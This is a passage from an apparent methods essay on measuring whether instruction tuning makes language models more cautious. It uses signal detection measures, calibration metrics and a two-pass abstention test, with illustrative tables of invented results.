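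With the corrected grades, Llama Instruct, which had the better ECE, also discriminates better than Mistral on both measures. The reanalysis also used different bins. With those bins, correcting the grades moved Mistral's AUROC from the highest of the three models, at 0.86, to the lowest. Of the answers that the corrected program still marks wrong, 18% are right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

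Comparing the base and Instruct versions of Llama tests the effect of tuning directly. In the March results, d_a was almost the same for both, but c was 0.48 lower for the Instruct version. Cacioli took this as a sign that tuning mainly changes the threshold. If so, tuning made the model more liberal, not more conservative. However, AUROC was clearly lower for the Instruct version in March, and most of that gap disappeared in the reanalysis. The revision does not report c, so the difference in c is still based on the faulty grades.

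The criterion c also probably does not measure readiness to answer in this experiment, because the models were not deciding whether to answer. It describes where their token probabilities fell relative to the bins. Dong and colleagues point out that this puts the criterion on each model's own confidence scale. A lower c for the Instruct version could therefore reflect the higher token probabilities that tuning often produces.

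The study's results at two other temperatures support this interpretation. The study describes responses at low temperatures as conservative, but c was about −2.88 at a temperature of 0.1 and −1.40 at 2.0, so the measured criterion was more liberal at the lower temperature. At low temperature, a model nearly always writes its most likely tokens, so its answers have high probabilities whether they are right or wrong.

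The other result comes from adding a system prompt that called for caution. Llama Instruct then declined 10.6% of questions and Mistral 8.0%. This c did not reflect that obvious increase in abstention, since it changed by only 0.01 to 0.11, and in the liberal direction.

The evidence variable reflects both whether an answer is true and how familiar its wording is. Cacioli found that most models gave reference answers lower probabilities than wrong answers they had generated themselves. But the probabilities clearly separated reference answers from randomly chosen wrong answers, with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. The models therefore had information about which answers were true, but the fluency of their own wrong answers obscured much of it.

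Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 also improved the base model's discrimination on TriviaQA (AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86) while its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%. All three models were small and compressed to about five bits per weight, and only one was a base model, so the study would be weak evidence about tuning in general even with perfect grading.

### Whether another measure of confidence agrees

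Tuning can lower one kind of expected calibration error (ECE) while raising another, as it did for several of the matched pairs tested on multiple-choice questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also change which factors affect a confidence score. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested 12 scores on six models and three tasks: translation, questions about a passage, and school mathematics. The scores used token probabilities, agreement among samples, or both.

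The study's measure of "calibration" is really a measure of discrimination. It discards outputs in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, and tracks the quality of those that remain. The result, known as the prediction–rejection ratio, is

(area for the confidence score − area for random order) / (area for ideal order − area for random order)

where each area is the one under the curve of average quality. A score of 1 means that confidence identifies the worst outputs perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

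Confidence often rose without any improvement in the output. The researchers trained BART, a small language model, to answer questions about a passage. From one pass through the data to the next, its token probabilities rose without better answers in 45.5% of cases and with better answers in only 9.5%. In one example, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. Before supervised fine-tuning, it correctly answered yes with a confidence of 0.39. Afterward, it wrongly answered no with a confidence of 0.70.

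The study's nearly even split between cases of worsened and improved discrimination may be partly an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the changes for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. For BART on passage questions, for example, they are +0.626 and −0.638. Entropy is high when a model is uncertain, so this pattern would appear if the researchers had treated high entropy as high confidence.

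Average token probability alone gives more consistent results. Its discrimination improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six for passage questions, but worsened in four of the six for mathematics. Some of the improvement probably came from the models learning the task, since before SFT they often didn't properly attempt it.

The best reply to this objection is that the claim concerns a model's outputs, not its internal confidence. A researcher who counts answers and abstentions doesn't need a confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to state which kind of confidence they tested, and a suitably narrow claim can be sound even if other measures give different results. For instance, a researcher could soundly claim that a model's written percentages fell, but couldn't infer from the probabilities of option letters that the model answers open questions more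 carefully.

### Whether the result holds on other tasks

Tuning can have opposite effects on different tasks. In Laubrock's experiments, it made models worse at judging who had written a text and better at judging negated statements. The format of the questions also matters. In Cacioli's March study, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose the right answer from four options 97.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the base model. But on open questions, the base model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, as measured by d_a.

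Thresholds also vary between tasks. Dong and colleagues measured how readily models approved using a physical tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room, and compared the results with c on four benchmarks about when to act. The correlation was −0.01 for When2Call and close to zero for two others. It was 0.51 for the fourth, but that figure depended on three models. How conservative a model is on one of these tests therefore only weakly predicts how conservative it is on the others.

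However, a change in the threshold can carry over to other benchmarks even when its starting level does not. Dong and colleagues trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves and scored 23 combinations of model and external benchmark. The starting value of c depended on the benchmark, but training moved it towards acting in all 23. The benchmarks included planning questions and requests for software tools, which differed greatly from the training questions.

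This suggests that tuning could shift a threshold across many tasks, but it doesn't show that ordinary instruction tuning does. That training had a single, narrow aim, while a developer's pipeline changes many behaviors at once. None of the benchmarks tested recall of obscure facts. Without further tests, it is safest to limit the claim to the type of question tested, for example that a model became more conservative on short trivia questions.

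### The case for a single metric

A single number is easy to calculate, report and compare. It also gives researchers less freedom to pick the result that supports their view. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. The reports covered dozens of other benchmarks, so developers may be more willing to add one number to a table than a set of diagnostic tests. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so researchers need only add a confidence value for each answer to calculate a calibration score.

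The argument for a single metric is strongest when the relative harm of errors is fixed. Suppose a hospital decides that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and that an abstention is worth nothing. It can then choose the model with the highest average score under this rule, whether that model knows more, is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or has a more suitable threshold for abstaining. The Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities, is a similar summary for models that report their confidence.

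But the best model for a given wrong-answer penalty may not be the most conservative. The table compares the base model and two tuned models from the earlier signal detection example under three such penalties. Compared with the base model, model A had a higher threshold, and model B had almost the same threshold but discriminated better.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Base model | Model A | Model B |
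|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | −20 | 0 | 15 |

With a penalty of 1, the base model and model A have the same score despite their different thresholds. Model B always has the best score, but not because it is more cautious. The score is therefore enough to choose a model when the penalty is known, but not to explain how tuning changed the model.

However, a single metric can sometimes support a claim about caution. If a researcher changes only the system prompt and asks the same model the same questions, the model's stored knowledge stays constant. Pan and colleagues found that discrimination also changed little on average under these conditions, so a large rise in abstention is reasonable evidence of a higher threshold for answering. The same rise between a base model and an instruct model is harder to interpret, because tuning can change knowledge, discrimination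 and the threshold all at once.

### The smallest set of measurements

The main part of a sufficient test is the two-pass method that Pan and colleagues used to calculate the Refusal Index. On the first pass, the model may answer or decline each question. On the second, it must answer the questions it declined. The second pass shows how many right and wrong answers the model withheld, and researchers need those counts to calculate H and FA.

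The invented results below are for the model from the opening example, whose abstention rate rose from 22% to 40% on 1,000 questions.

| Result | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 450 | 420 |
| Answered, wrong | 330 | 180 |
| Declined, right when required to answer | 50 | 100 |
| Declined, wrong when required to answer | 170 | 300 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| FA | 0.66 | 0.38 |
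| d' | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| c | −0.85 | −0.28 |

These results support the developer's claim. The tuned model gives a smaller share of both its wrong answers and its right ones. Better discrimination alone would not normally make a model withhold more right answers. The exact values of d' and c depend on the evidence following normal distributions, but this pattern is informative even if it doesn't. The share of best answers that are right rose only from 50% to 52%, so a change in knowledge cannot explain the result.

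If H had risen while FA fell, the developer would have had evidence of better discrimination, but not necessarily of greater caution. The developer could not have distinguished better discrimination from greater caution using the abstention rate alone.

When the test compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one, off-task replies must have their own category. The base model also needs examples that show how to decline, and the share of such examples can affect how often it does so. The researcher should therefore give both models the same mix of answered and declined examples, then repeat the test with a different mix. Both models should also run at the same numerical precision. People should check a sample of each model's graded answers, because the grading program's overall error rate can hide a bias against the model that writes longer answers.

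A tuned model might decline more questions than its base model because its threshold for answering is higher, or because its threshold is the same but it is less confident. To tell these apart, a researcher could measure semantic confidence by sampling several answers to each question, with declining not allowed, then use a separate set of graded questions to convert that confidence into an estimated chance of being right. If the tuned model declines more often than the base model at the same estimated chance, its threshold is higher. If the two models decline equally often at every estimated chance, the threshold is the same, and the tuned model declines more overall because its estimated chance is low on more questions.

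The researcher should then repeat the two-pass test with another wording and another kind of factual question. The same method works for hedging if the researcher treats plain assertions as answers and hedged ones as abstentions. For long texts, the researcher also needs to count the claims and measure how specific they are. These tests would support a claim about only one pair of models, so a claim about instruction tuning in general would require repeating them on several pairs from different developers.
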